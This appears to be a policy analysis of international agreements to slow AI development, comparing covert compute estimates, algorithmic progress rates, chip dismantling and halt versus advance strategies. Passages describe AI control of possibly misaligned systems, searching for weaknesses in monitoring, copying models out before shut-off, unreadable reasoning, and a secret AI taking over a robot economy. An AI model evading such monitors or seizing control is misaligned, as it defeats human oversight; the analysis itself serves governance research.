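This would probably be enough to monitor declared companies, but it would reveal little about undeclared projects. Governments would depend on chip records and intelligence to detect those. Some of these records already exist. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chip makers to verify who their customers were and how well those customers protected the chips from theft.

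### How much compute could stay hidden?

In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project gives a median estimate that China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute if it began a competent effort a year before the deal. It gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part of Plan A competently. It covers what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, though American officials might still be suspicious. The team thinks an American project could hide a similar share but has studied that case less closely.

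Other published percentages look inconsistent with this estimate, partly because they are shares of different totals. In *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and AI research uses about half of them. The table converts each percentage into chips using these numbers.

| Figure | What it is a share of | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (range 0.1–1.4%) | World AI compute that China could divert | 1 million (200,000–2.8 million) |
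| 1 part in 200 | World compute used for AI research, compared with the covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 |
| 1.5% that inspectors fail to locate | World AI compute | 3 million |
| The same 1.5% | China's AI compute, if China has a tenth of the world's | 300,000 |
| About 1% outside large data centres | World AI compute | 2 million, most of it not hidden |

The 500,000 chips in the scenario are therefore 0.25 percent of the world's compute, half the team's median estimate of 0.5 percent. That median has also been given as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be 0.5 percent of 300 million. The world could plausibly reach that total by the time governments signed a deal later in 2029.

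Alexander expects inspectors to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and assumes, as a worst case, that China has hidden the other 1.5 percent. That share is slightly above the top of the AI Futures Project's range, so it is better read as a cautious upper figure than as a typical one. He also writes that the United States could be sure of at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips, which would leave a secret project only a tenth as large as in his worst case.

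China's small share of world compute makes the larger figures harder to believe. To hide 0.5 percent of the world's compute, China would have to hide about one in 20 of its own chips, and to hide 1.5 percent, about one in seven. A member of the MIRI team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a halt agreement, but says nobody really knows.

Smuggling provides some evidence of how many chips governments can lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and perhaps 3 percent of the world's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the likely total left no public evidence.

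These chips entered China when no foreign inspectors were counting them there and the Chinese government had no agreement that would give it a reason to hide them. A deal would change both conditions. Even so, a government that started tracking chips only at signing would have large gaps in its records. In the scenario, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 0.3 percent of the world total by 2029, but that is still more than the scenario's covert project has.

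### How fast could a hidden project advance?

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived about a year after the deal if companies had kept racing. The next table shows how long a covert project might take to do that year's work. The table assumes the leading company has 18 percent of the world's compute, as in the earlier estimates for outsiders, and uses half of it for research. A covert project has no customers to serve, so it can use all its chips for research.

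The middle column of times uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much compute speeds up automated research. The columns on either side repeat the two guesses used for outsiders.

| Hidden share of world compute | Leading company's research compute, compared with the project's | If speed grows with the square root of compute | If ten times the compute gives five times the speed | If speed is proportional to compute |
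|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 times | 9½ years | 23 years | 90 years |
| 0.25% | 36 times | 6 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| 0.5% | 18 times | 4 years | 7½ years | 18 years |
| 1.5% | 6 times | 2½ years | 3½ years | 6 years |

The AI Futures Project's figure of more than a decade matches the middle estimate for the scenario's 500,000 chips. Alexander applies that figure to a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute, which looks optimistic, since such a project would finish in three and a half years under the middle rule. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed than this arithmetic and may include delays that the table leaves out, such as a shortage of researchers willing to work in secret.

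**Chip wear** could greatly slow a small project. A critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* believes most AI chips break after about five years of use. MIRI's team also expects the hidden stock to shrink but knows of no good estimate of how fast. Suppose half the chips failed every five years and the project could not replace them. On the middle rule, the median project would need between 13 and 14 years instead of seven and a half. The project with 500,000 chips would never finish, because its chips would wear out after it had done about five-sixths of the work. A project with 1.5 percent would be delayed by only about nine months.

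**Better algorithms**, however, could let a secret project succeed with fewer chips. Some critics think researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. One points out that, by a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. By that measure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have the computing power of more than a million brains, which would be enough for superintelligence if a project knew how to use it as efficiently as a brain does.

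Nobody has such a method today, and another participant in the discussion argued that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The AI Futures Project agrees that covert projects would get hold of published algorithms. This is one reason Plan A limits algorithmic progress and relies more on additional chips, which inspectors can guard.

### Would anyone find it?

The secret project in *AI 2040* would have 500,000 H100-equivalents, about six times the estimated compute of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. That many actual H100s would draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips would use less electricity for the same work. *AI 2040* says that inspectors or spies would very probably, but not certainly, detect a project of this size.

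The critic who raised the issue of chip wear estimates a more than 70 percent chance that espionage would uncover a covert project. That estimate is for a stricter agreement than Plan A. Under that agreement, governments have already destroyed much of the equipment for making advanced chips and are watching closely for violations. The estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't cover how long discovery would take.

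If the chance of discovery were 70 percent over ten years, at a constant rate, it would be about 11 percent a year. A project that needed four years would then have a 62 percent chance of finishing undiscovered, and one that needed 12 years would have a 24 percent chance. A small project may be easier to hide at any given moment, but it has to stay hidden for much longer.

The history of secret weapons programmes supports both optimism and pessimism. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. But Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, before it started operating. The Soviet case is more worrying for AI, because early suspicions did not stop the programme.

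### Does hiding get easier with time?

A covert project would find it harder to add chips once inspectors were watching the factories. It would also have to keep more people quiet for longer, while verification improved. The AI Futures Project expects lie detection and better monitoring to make governments very confident by 2040 that no large covert project exists. If these methods work, the risk of undetected cheating would be highest in the first several years, when governments would still rely on incomplete records and ordinary inspections.

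But growth in legal compute would make inspectors' work harder. To rule out a hidden stock of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2029, they would have to account for 99.5 percent of the world's total. If that total grew a hundredfold, as Forethought expects it to by 2033 under Plan A, they would have to account for 99.995 percent to rule out a stock that size. Monitoring every new chip from the factory onwards would make this possible, but even a tiny error rate could leave that much compute unaccounted for.

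Ordinary electronics could eventually become a problem too. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, far too many for a government to use secretly. At present growth rates, production of these devices would double by the mid-2030s. Plan A raises the possibility of then limiting production or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI.

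AI could also make spying harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available but fill it with noise and disinformation, and concludes that human sources will become more important. If so, better satellites and sensors may not steadily improve governments' chances of finding a secret project.

The date of the agreement also matters. A co-author of *AI 2040* worries much more about covert projects if governments sign after AI has begun to automate its own development, because a hidden project would then start with more capable systems and have less work left to do. In the scenario, governments sign about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and the co-author would prefer that they sign earlier.

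### Would either government try?

The critic who expects espionage to succeed also doubts that the United States or China would start a covert project, because governments frightened enough to sign such a drastic agreement would also fear their own secret AI. Nobody else would be likely to have 100,000 hidden chips.

Another participant replied that fear would do more to lower the limit governments chose than to reduce their temptation to exceed it. Very frightened governments would agree on a low limit, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly beyond it. For example, if both governments considered a certain level of AI fairly safe but set the limit well below it to leave a margin for error, either could secretly build AI somewhat better than the limit allowed without expecting a catastrophe. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would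 benefit them.

Fear probably discourages a secret race all the way to superintelligence, but it is less effective at discouraging a small secret programme meant as insurance. A government that could not rule out a rival's project might want one of its own, and both could then violate an agreement that neither had wanted to break. The AI Futures Project author who gives the 20 percent estimate says the chance that either side would attempt a significant covert project may be low.

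### What the 20 percent means

The 20 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the AI Futures Project's analysis. A covert project can overtake the deal only if somebody starts one, nobody stops it in time and it makes enough progress within ten years. If these three conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 58 percent to give 20 percent overall. But the team thinks an attempt may be unlikely, expects a large project to be detected and says success would take more than a decade.

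Some of the difference may arise because a project could go much faster than the central estimate. The 20 percent also includes projects that the other parties discover too late to stop without abandoning the agreement. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further research could improve the analysis considerably.

More optimistic assumptions give a much lower risk. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a government tries, a 30 percent chance that its project escapes discovery, and an even chance that an undiscovered project is fast enough. The overall risk is then 5 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show how strongly the risk depends on whether anyone tries and how good spies are at finding secret projects.

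If the 20 percent estimate of covert-project risk is right and independent of the roughly even chance of breakdown or impairment, an agreement has about a 40 percent chance of getting through ten years without either problem. The two risks probably overlap, since discovering a covert project could cause a breakdown. Most of the covert-project risk would come late in the decade, because only an unusually large or efficient project could finish within five years. Secret cheating is therefore more likely to prevent a slowdown from lasting 15 years than to end it after three.

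An agreement could survive the discovery of a secret project. The other parties could demand that the project close, impose sanctions or, under MIRI's proposal, eventually destroy its computers. But they might instead decide that the limits no longer protected them and start racing again. Even a successful project might not bring military dominance immediately. The same critic argues that most routes to it require robots, factories and more chips, which other countries would probably notice and could bomb. This protection would be weaker under Plan A, because a large robot economy would already exist and a secretly built AI might find ways to take over part of it.

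A false alarm could be almost as damaging as a real secret project. If inspectors could not find 1.5 percent of the world's chips, most of them might be broken or lost, but nobody could prove it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

One proposal for reducing this uncertainty is a closely supervised international "shadow" project, limited to as many chips as a covert project might have. Its progress would show governments how far a covert project could have got. The MIRI team member who describes the idea has mixed feelings, because the shadow project might itself build the dangerous AI the agreement was meant to prevent.

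## How much would better algorithms and chips shorten a slowdown?

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous AI, so a fixed limit on training compute will eventually fail, even if nobody cheats. How long the limit lasts depends on how far below the dangerous level it is first set and how fast that level falls.

Suppose that dangerous AI needs R times the permitted compute when governments sign, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. The limit then fails after t years:

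t = ln R / ln g

If R is 1,000, the limit lasts about 6.3 years when the requirement falls threefold a year and about 17 years when it falls 1.5-fold a year. Nobody knows the true value of R, but an error in R matters less than an error in g. At the threefold rate, a limit ten times stricter would last only 2.1 years longer.

Better chips make the limit easier to break, but they don't weaken it the way better algorithms do, because the limit counts arithmetic operations and a faster chip doesn't change the count. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same cluster would cost about $36,000 ten years later, and many more people could afford one.

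### How fast is the requirement falling?

Most researchers measure how fast the required training compute is falling by finding models that match an older model's test scores with less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the fall at two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates agree on a halving time of six to eight months, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. However, one of the three comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the cost of running AI, not of training it.

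Some newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. At the low end, experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply about 2.2-fold a year for training runs of 10^23 operations.

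| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a limit with a 1,000-fold margin fails |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 8.6 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.9 to 10 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3 years |
| Epoch AI, 80 percent range | 2- to 50-fold | 1.8 to 10 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

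The evidence for all these numbers is thin. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often fit trends to a handful of models, and Epoch AI found that a few such trends imply absurd rates of 30,000-fold a year or more. Statistical models use more of the data but rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the rate in one of Epoch AI's studies as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimated how much capability improves each year on a fixed training budget, and its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the same scale.

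The 60-fold figure probably overstates the threat to a halt. It measures how fast developers reach a level that another developer has already reached, and they can often do so by learning from the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, called distillation, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Under a halt, no model at the dangerous level would exist to learn from. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought that 60-fold was too high even for catching up, and that threefold was too low. For a halt, a rate between twofold and tenfold a year seems most plausible, which would use up a thousandfold margin in three to ten years.

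### Would a limit on compute slow down algorithms too?

The formula treats g as fixed, but a compute limit might reduce it. Some algorithmic improvements save the same proportion of compute in a training run of any size. Others are scale-dependent, which means they save a larger proportion in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains this distinction.

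*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older network design, in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the transformer would need over 20,000 times less. Most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, companies became more efficient largely because they were training ever larger models, and a cap on size would prevent many further gains.

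The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, though, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily, and a compute limit would not stop people from improving data.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. In its model, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete grows in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute slows both algorithmic progress and the growth in task length. But the model excludes, by assumption, runaway improvement of AI software by AI itself, the process that a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

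Algorithmic progress would have to slow by about 63 percent for a 1,000-fold margin to last 17 years instead of 6.3. A compute limit might cause part of that reduction without rules on research, but relying on this would be risky.

### The halt agreement: lower the limits and restrict research

Scher and colleagues set two thresholds, 10^24 operations for a ban and 10^22 for monitoring, as starting points that governments could change during negotiations or afterwards. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the head of a new international agency could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it. The council would decide by majority vote if its members could not agree within 24 hours.

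The treaty also separately limits post-training to 10^23 operations, and post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Without this rule, a developer could keep improving a model already trained with far more than 10^24 operations.

Adjustable limits help for a few years. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the agency would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 operations after about four years to keep permitted models from becoming more capable. After ten years, the threshold would have to be about 1.7 × 10^19 operations, which no inspector could enforce because a single H100 can perform that many in under ten hours at half its maximum speed.

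*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) distinguishes two problems that better algorithms and chips create. The first is that dangerous training becomes possible below the legal threshold, which governments can solve by lowering the threshold. The second is that it becomes possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and lowering the threshold doesn't help with that.

On the draft's numbers, these problems would arrive close together. Sixteen H100s at half speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year, a quarter of the 10^24 limit. If the requirement kept falling threefold a year, an unmonitored cluster could train dangerous AI about 15 months after the original limit failed. The agency could then require monitoring of smaller clusters, but it would have to monitor more owners each time it lowered the threshold. Developers might also link several small clusters over the internet.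 Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

This is why the MIRI proposals restrict research as well as compute. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. They would be hard to enforce because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might keep inspectors out of classified AI programmes. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress made despite the restrictions as almost impossible to reverse, whereas recovering untracked chips is only difficult.

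### AI 2040: slow the algorithms and let compute grow

*AI 2040* relies mainly on monitored compute, because nobody can recall an idea once it has spread. When its governments permit better methods, they favour ones that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises or software designed for particular chips.

Regulation is supposed to hold back the remaining progress, with openness as a support. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that companies would have little reason to race for new methods if competitors could see them immediately. Critics reply that publication is itself a reward, since AI companies used to attract researchers by letting them publish. One *AI 2040* author found this persuasive and accepted that holding back progress would depend mostly on regulation.

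*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* proposes tradable permits for several of the plan's limits, but says that rules on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way.

One critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* doubts that such rules could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, which India's lenient regulator has approved, and academics notice that the company's model seems subtly smarter. The American agency has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined for environmental reasons, and by the time it contacts India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the method may make models more deceptive, and the US president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a slightly worse score.

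The transparency plan would partly address this by making the company's code public. Regulators would not have to rely on a vague paper, and thousands of outsiders could look for problems. But the plan would do less about slow agencies and distracted presidents, and it would help competitors copy the method even faster.

A twofold slowdown would still be valuable. If it cut the rate of improvement from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, a 1,000-fold margin would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3. If the rate before the slowdown were tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the margin would last six years instead of three. Under Plan A, the relevant margin is between the compute a covert project has and the compute dangerous AI needs, because legal compute keeps growing.

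### How much would a covert project learn?

The more open the research, the more a covert project can copy. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares three arrangements that would allow AI to keep advancing:

- **Total research transparency**, which the authors recommend, makes nearly all algorithms and code public but keeps model weights and much of the training data secret.
- **Filtered transparency** confines research to secure sites. Auditors from both countries work inside and publish partly redacted reports. Researchers can come and go, and would probably take many ideas with them.
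- **Algorithmic security** also keeps the researchers and auditors inside and stops them from communicating with anyone outside.

A co-author of *AI 2040* estimated how much progress a covert project could use under each. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute. A project can copy the first half by learning the methods, and the second by stealing a trained model's weights, which spares it the compute used in training. The share of progress it can use is therefore the average of the leakage rates for methods and weights.

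| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Calculation | Progress a covert project could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | (67 + 10) / 2 | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | (47 + 1) / 2 | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | (14 + 0.1) / 2 | 7% |

The co-author's original table labels 67, 47 and 14 percent as the share *defended*, which must be a mistake. The transparency plan gives the same three numbers as the share leaked. Reading them as the share defended would also produce totals of about 22, 27 and 43 percent, which would mean that the most secretive arrangement leaked the most.

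If 38 percent of progress leaked, ten years of permitted progress would give a covert project almost four years' worth, compared with about eight months under algorithmic security. These figures are averages, and the actual gain would depend partly on luck, because a thief either gets a model's weights or doesn't. If three-quarters of progress came from compute and the rest from algorithms, leakage under total transparency would fall to about 24 percent, the same as under filtered transparency with an even split. This is the main numerical argument for Plan A's preference for compute.

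The authors accept the extra leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. The co-author estimates that the public and the wider government would see 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions under total transparency, 40 percent under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security. The authors call their leakage figures very rough. They say they are not security experts and invite those who are to make their own estimates.

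The table also leaves out models that people already have. One critic points out that newly published methods might make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. A covert project, or even a private group, could then start from a downloaded model and skip the most expensive part of training.

### Restricting or dismantling chip supply

Several critics would reverse Plan A's approach by restricting chips and worrying less about algorithms. The Lightcone staff member who expects chip limits to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases assumes that research on algorithms would continue but that scarce compute would slow it.

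A member of the AI Futures Project tested a similar idea in the team's forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions. With no restrictions, AI fully automates coding in 2030, and superintelligence follows 16 months later. If the compute available for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, AI doesn't fully automate coding until 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years. Superintelligence therefore arrives at least 12 or 13 years later than it would without restrictions.

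If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, automated coding arrives in March 2031 and superintelligence about four years later. The freeze then causes a delay of less than four years, and waiting two years to start it loses roughly 70 percent of the benefit. By 2029, companies would already own nearly enough chips to automate coding, and they would keep those chips during a freeze.

The model therefore comes close to the 15-to-30-year estimate only if the freeze starts almost immediately. An agreement that began in 2029, as in *AI 2040*, would probably have to remove existing chips to gain that much time. Another participant in the debate expected that stopping chip production worldwide would multiply the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3, because enough chips to build superhuman AI may already exist.

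**Dismantling production** would go further. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and close the factories that make them. They would compensate the companies and buy back unrecorded chips, perhaps at well above the market price. The essay argues that consumers would lose little apart from AI if a decade of progress in AI chips were undone, since phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. It also warns that the plan works less well with every year of delay, as chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread.

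The critic who doubts regulation of algorithms would also destroy the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for building them, and break up the teams that know how to use both. The critic estimates that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again. Governments could use those years to negotiate a new agreement. A breakdown would then be much less dangerous than under Plan A, where a compute overhang would already exist.

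This estimate is probably too high unless research on algorithms stops as well. Even if better methods cut the compute needed by only 1.5-fold a year, it would be 58 times lower after a decade. A country that wanted to race would then not have to rebuild the whole industry, and older or less efficient factories might be enough.

One *AI 2040* author said dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of monitored data centres, but it might support the most powerful AI project in a world that had destroyed the rest. By 2040 such a project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The critic thinks spies would probably find it first.

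Dismantling would also be expensive, though the difference from Plan A may be smaller than it looks. The critic guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a stock-market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one from dismantling, because investors could not be sure that Plan A's initial halt would ever end.

### A method that needs little hardware

All of these plans assume that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of compute. Critics who expect a method that runs on modest hardware doubt this. One of them quotes a researcher who believes that progress towards such a method depends on people experimenting with small models, not on large data centres, and that tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence once they knew the method. A limit on large training runs would then become useless almost immediately.

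A member of the *AI 2040* team, replying under Mowshowitz's post, said that sudden breakthroughs of this kind, which work with far less compute than the frontier uses, have been rare. People have tried for many years to design AI that works more like a brain and have so far failed, which suggests that it is hard. The team member would worry more if there were reason to think that Plan A would lead to much more effort on the search, and acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier.

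The history of the transformer supports this reply. The transformer is among the largest single improvements on record, and it cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. To wipe out a 1,000-fold margin, a new method would need a gain about 140 times as large. But past researchers had little reason to look for methods that work on small computers, because they could usually get a bigger one. A strict compute limit would give thousands of researchers a reason to look.

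The critic proposes keeping the research secret. Only researchers with security clearance would work on advanced AI, Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories, and publishing a discovery would be a serious crime. One participant objected that both governments would then know any efficient method their researchers found, and each could run it without the other noticing. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, putting the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery. An *AI 2040* author added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

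The risk of such a discovery grows with the length of a slowdown. If the risk were 1 percent a year, it would add up to about 10 percent over the decade in *AI 2040* and 26 percent over 30 years. Governments planning a halt of several decades therefore have more reason to restrict research, and would have to enforce those restrictions for longer.

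## Would a slowdown last longer if AI kept advancing, or if it stopped?

Plan A and the proposals for a full halt would all stop frontier development for years and eventually allow superintelligence. They differ over how capable AI should be when the long stop begins. Plan A would let AI become as good as top experts first, while Scher and colleagues would stop development before AI can automate AI research. In the version of Plan S that Eli Lifland finds most appealing, governments would halt progress for at least three to five years and then let AI advance much more slowly than under Plan A.

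Much of the dispute is about how long an agreement could last. People who expect one to fail within a decade or so want to get as much as possible out of it before then, while those who think a halt could hold for several decades see less reason to take risks early.

### The case for advancing

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he thinks any agreement could easily fail. If one collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time working with steadily better AI systems, and would have done much more than they could have under a halt. He still considers a three-year halt better than racing.

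He also guesses that a halt would be more fragile without the stabilising technology that better AI could provide, and that it would bring voters no benefits. Another supporter of scaling reports that in war games he took part in about an AI slowdown, the agreement often broke down. This is weak evidence, because players don't face the consequences of breaking a real treaty.

Researchers might not have to trust the AI systems that help them. Plan A relies on control, which means getting useful work out of an AI that may have bad goals while preventing it from doing harm. In the version that Astral Codex Ten describes, the systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. If this worked, AI could contribute tens of billions of researcher-years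 to alignment.

Scher and colleagues doubt that more advanced AI would help solve alignment. Early systems would have to be either aligned or controllable enough to do useful work despite being misaligned, and they consider both unlikely. One critic of Plan A adds that AI does not do well at the tasks that hold back the best alignment research. If so, several years of better AI would produce a lot of research without bringing a solution much closer.

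### The case for stopping first

Supporters of a halt think it would last longer because the rule is simple. A ban on training new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour leaves governments little to argue about. Under Plan A, regulators would have to judge repeatedly whether the next step was safe. One supporter also describes "no further" as a natural stopping point that rivals can recognise without bargaining over details. An agreement that allowed further advances might be weaker.

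Another participant cites human cloning as a technology that countries have held back. It is a weak precedent because cloning offers no military advantage and little profit.

Stopping early would also make inspections easier. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can concentrate on training as long as nobody has trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments also have to control who runs it and for what, which requires much more intrusive checks. The same applies to models that can automate AI research. Plan A would mean deliberately creating such models and then guarding them for years.

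But a halt is more complicated than it sounds. The MIRI proposal also restricts research, and its inspectors would have to tell whether a chip was running an old model or training a new one. Lifland agrees that the first phase of a halt would be easier to get right, and that Plan A carries a greater risk of catastrophe from advancing too fast. But governments that wanted to resume development after a halt would need regulators who could make the same difficult judgements.

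A long halt might give institutions time to improve. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one critic found it plausible that the great powers would be as friendly by 2126 as France and Germany are now, if the world made as much progress as Europe has since 1926. But an agreement signed in Europe in 1926 would have had to survive the Second World War to benefit from that progress. One of the scenario's authors thought a few decades might improve public debate and put the burden of proof on developers, but could also leave the world worse prepared.

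### What a breakdown would leave behind

On durability, the strongest argument for a halt is about what happens if the agreement fails anyway. Suppose governments sign when superintelligence is 12 months of full-speed work away. They make no progress towards it for five years, and then the agreement collapses. The table shows how much time would be left with different amounts of compute at that point, using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes automated research about five times faster.

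| AI compute during the five years | Compute at the collapse, compared with signing | Time left until superintelligence | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 32 times | About 1 month | 4 years 1 month |
| Stays the same | Equal | 12 months | 5 years |
| Falls by half | Half | About 19 months | 5 years 7 months |

In the first row, the compute overhang cancels only 11 months of the delay. It could never cancel more than 12, because only 12 months of work remained at signing. But it removes the period in which people could see dangerous AI coming and still negotiate a new agreement. A slowdown could therefore delay superintelligence by more than four years and still make its arrival more dangerous.

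This is the main worry behind Forethought's criticism that Plan A would fill the world with "dry tinder". By its estimates, a breakdown in 2040 could compress a year's progress into less than a day. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI already was. If an uncontrolled race was already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk was only 10 percent, and a compute shortage would have prevented a sudden burst of progress, the extra chips could make the world much more dangerous.

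A reader of a Forethought post on the subject objected in a comment that chips cannot speed up everything, because some experiments take time and researchers need the results of one before they can design the next. For example, if a year's progress required 20 experiments in a row, and each took at least three days, that progress would take at least two months however many chips were available. This makes the estimate of less than a day doubtful, but two months would still leave governments little time to react.

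A halt could create the same problem if chip factories kept growing. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion warned that decades of better and cheaper chips could make Plan S worse than no agreement, and favoured reducing the number of chips instead. Over time, hidden chips might also wear out, or their owners might sell them to a buy-back programme or get caught. Governments could then resume development with so little compute in the world that nobody could move very fast.

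The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so it would leave the chips in place under supervision. They acknowledge that a country might use those chips to race ahead before others could stop it, but they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. If the agreement broke down, countries would still have more work left to do than under Plan A, because AI would be less capable when the race resumed.

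Forethought suggests a compromise in which governments stop adding chips but let software improve slowly. Its best argument is that this would be easier to reverse. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but they would be very reluctant to destroy a huge stock once it existed.

The drawback is that extra compute can make AI safer. People can follow the thinking of a large model that reasons in ordinary language, whereas a smaller model might reach the same ability by reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read. Better software would also leak more easily than chips. A reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that software progress is less predictable, since a new method might suddenly make AI learn much faster. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software.

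### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A would address this by building new data centres where they would be destroyed if the deal failed. The United States would put its new centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its centres there, so each would destroy its own before its rival could seize them. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of compute at home, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal.

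A co-author of *AI 2040* says the centres have to be so exposed because, if they were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might capture and hold them, or neither might bother to destroy them. The co-author expects any of these to be worse than each country wrecking its own equipment.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees another advantage. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he points out that a country that triggered the destruction would lose its own compute too, which makes this power harder to abuse than the power to switch off everyone else's AI.

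The remedy would work only if governments discovered cheating quickly. Forethought points out that a country with millions of expert-level AI systems could use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. If it hid a burst of research for even a few days, it might finish the research, or copy its best models and methods to a safe place, before anyone destroyed the chips. It might also disable the shut-off system and fly in troops to defend its data centres. To make this harder, Forethought proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse to search for such weaknesses, and keeping each country's forces far from its own data centres.

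A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, it might have to put some of its data centres near China and others near the United States. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's compute on its own. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy part of it, and China might side with Europe instead.

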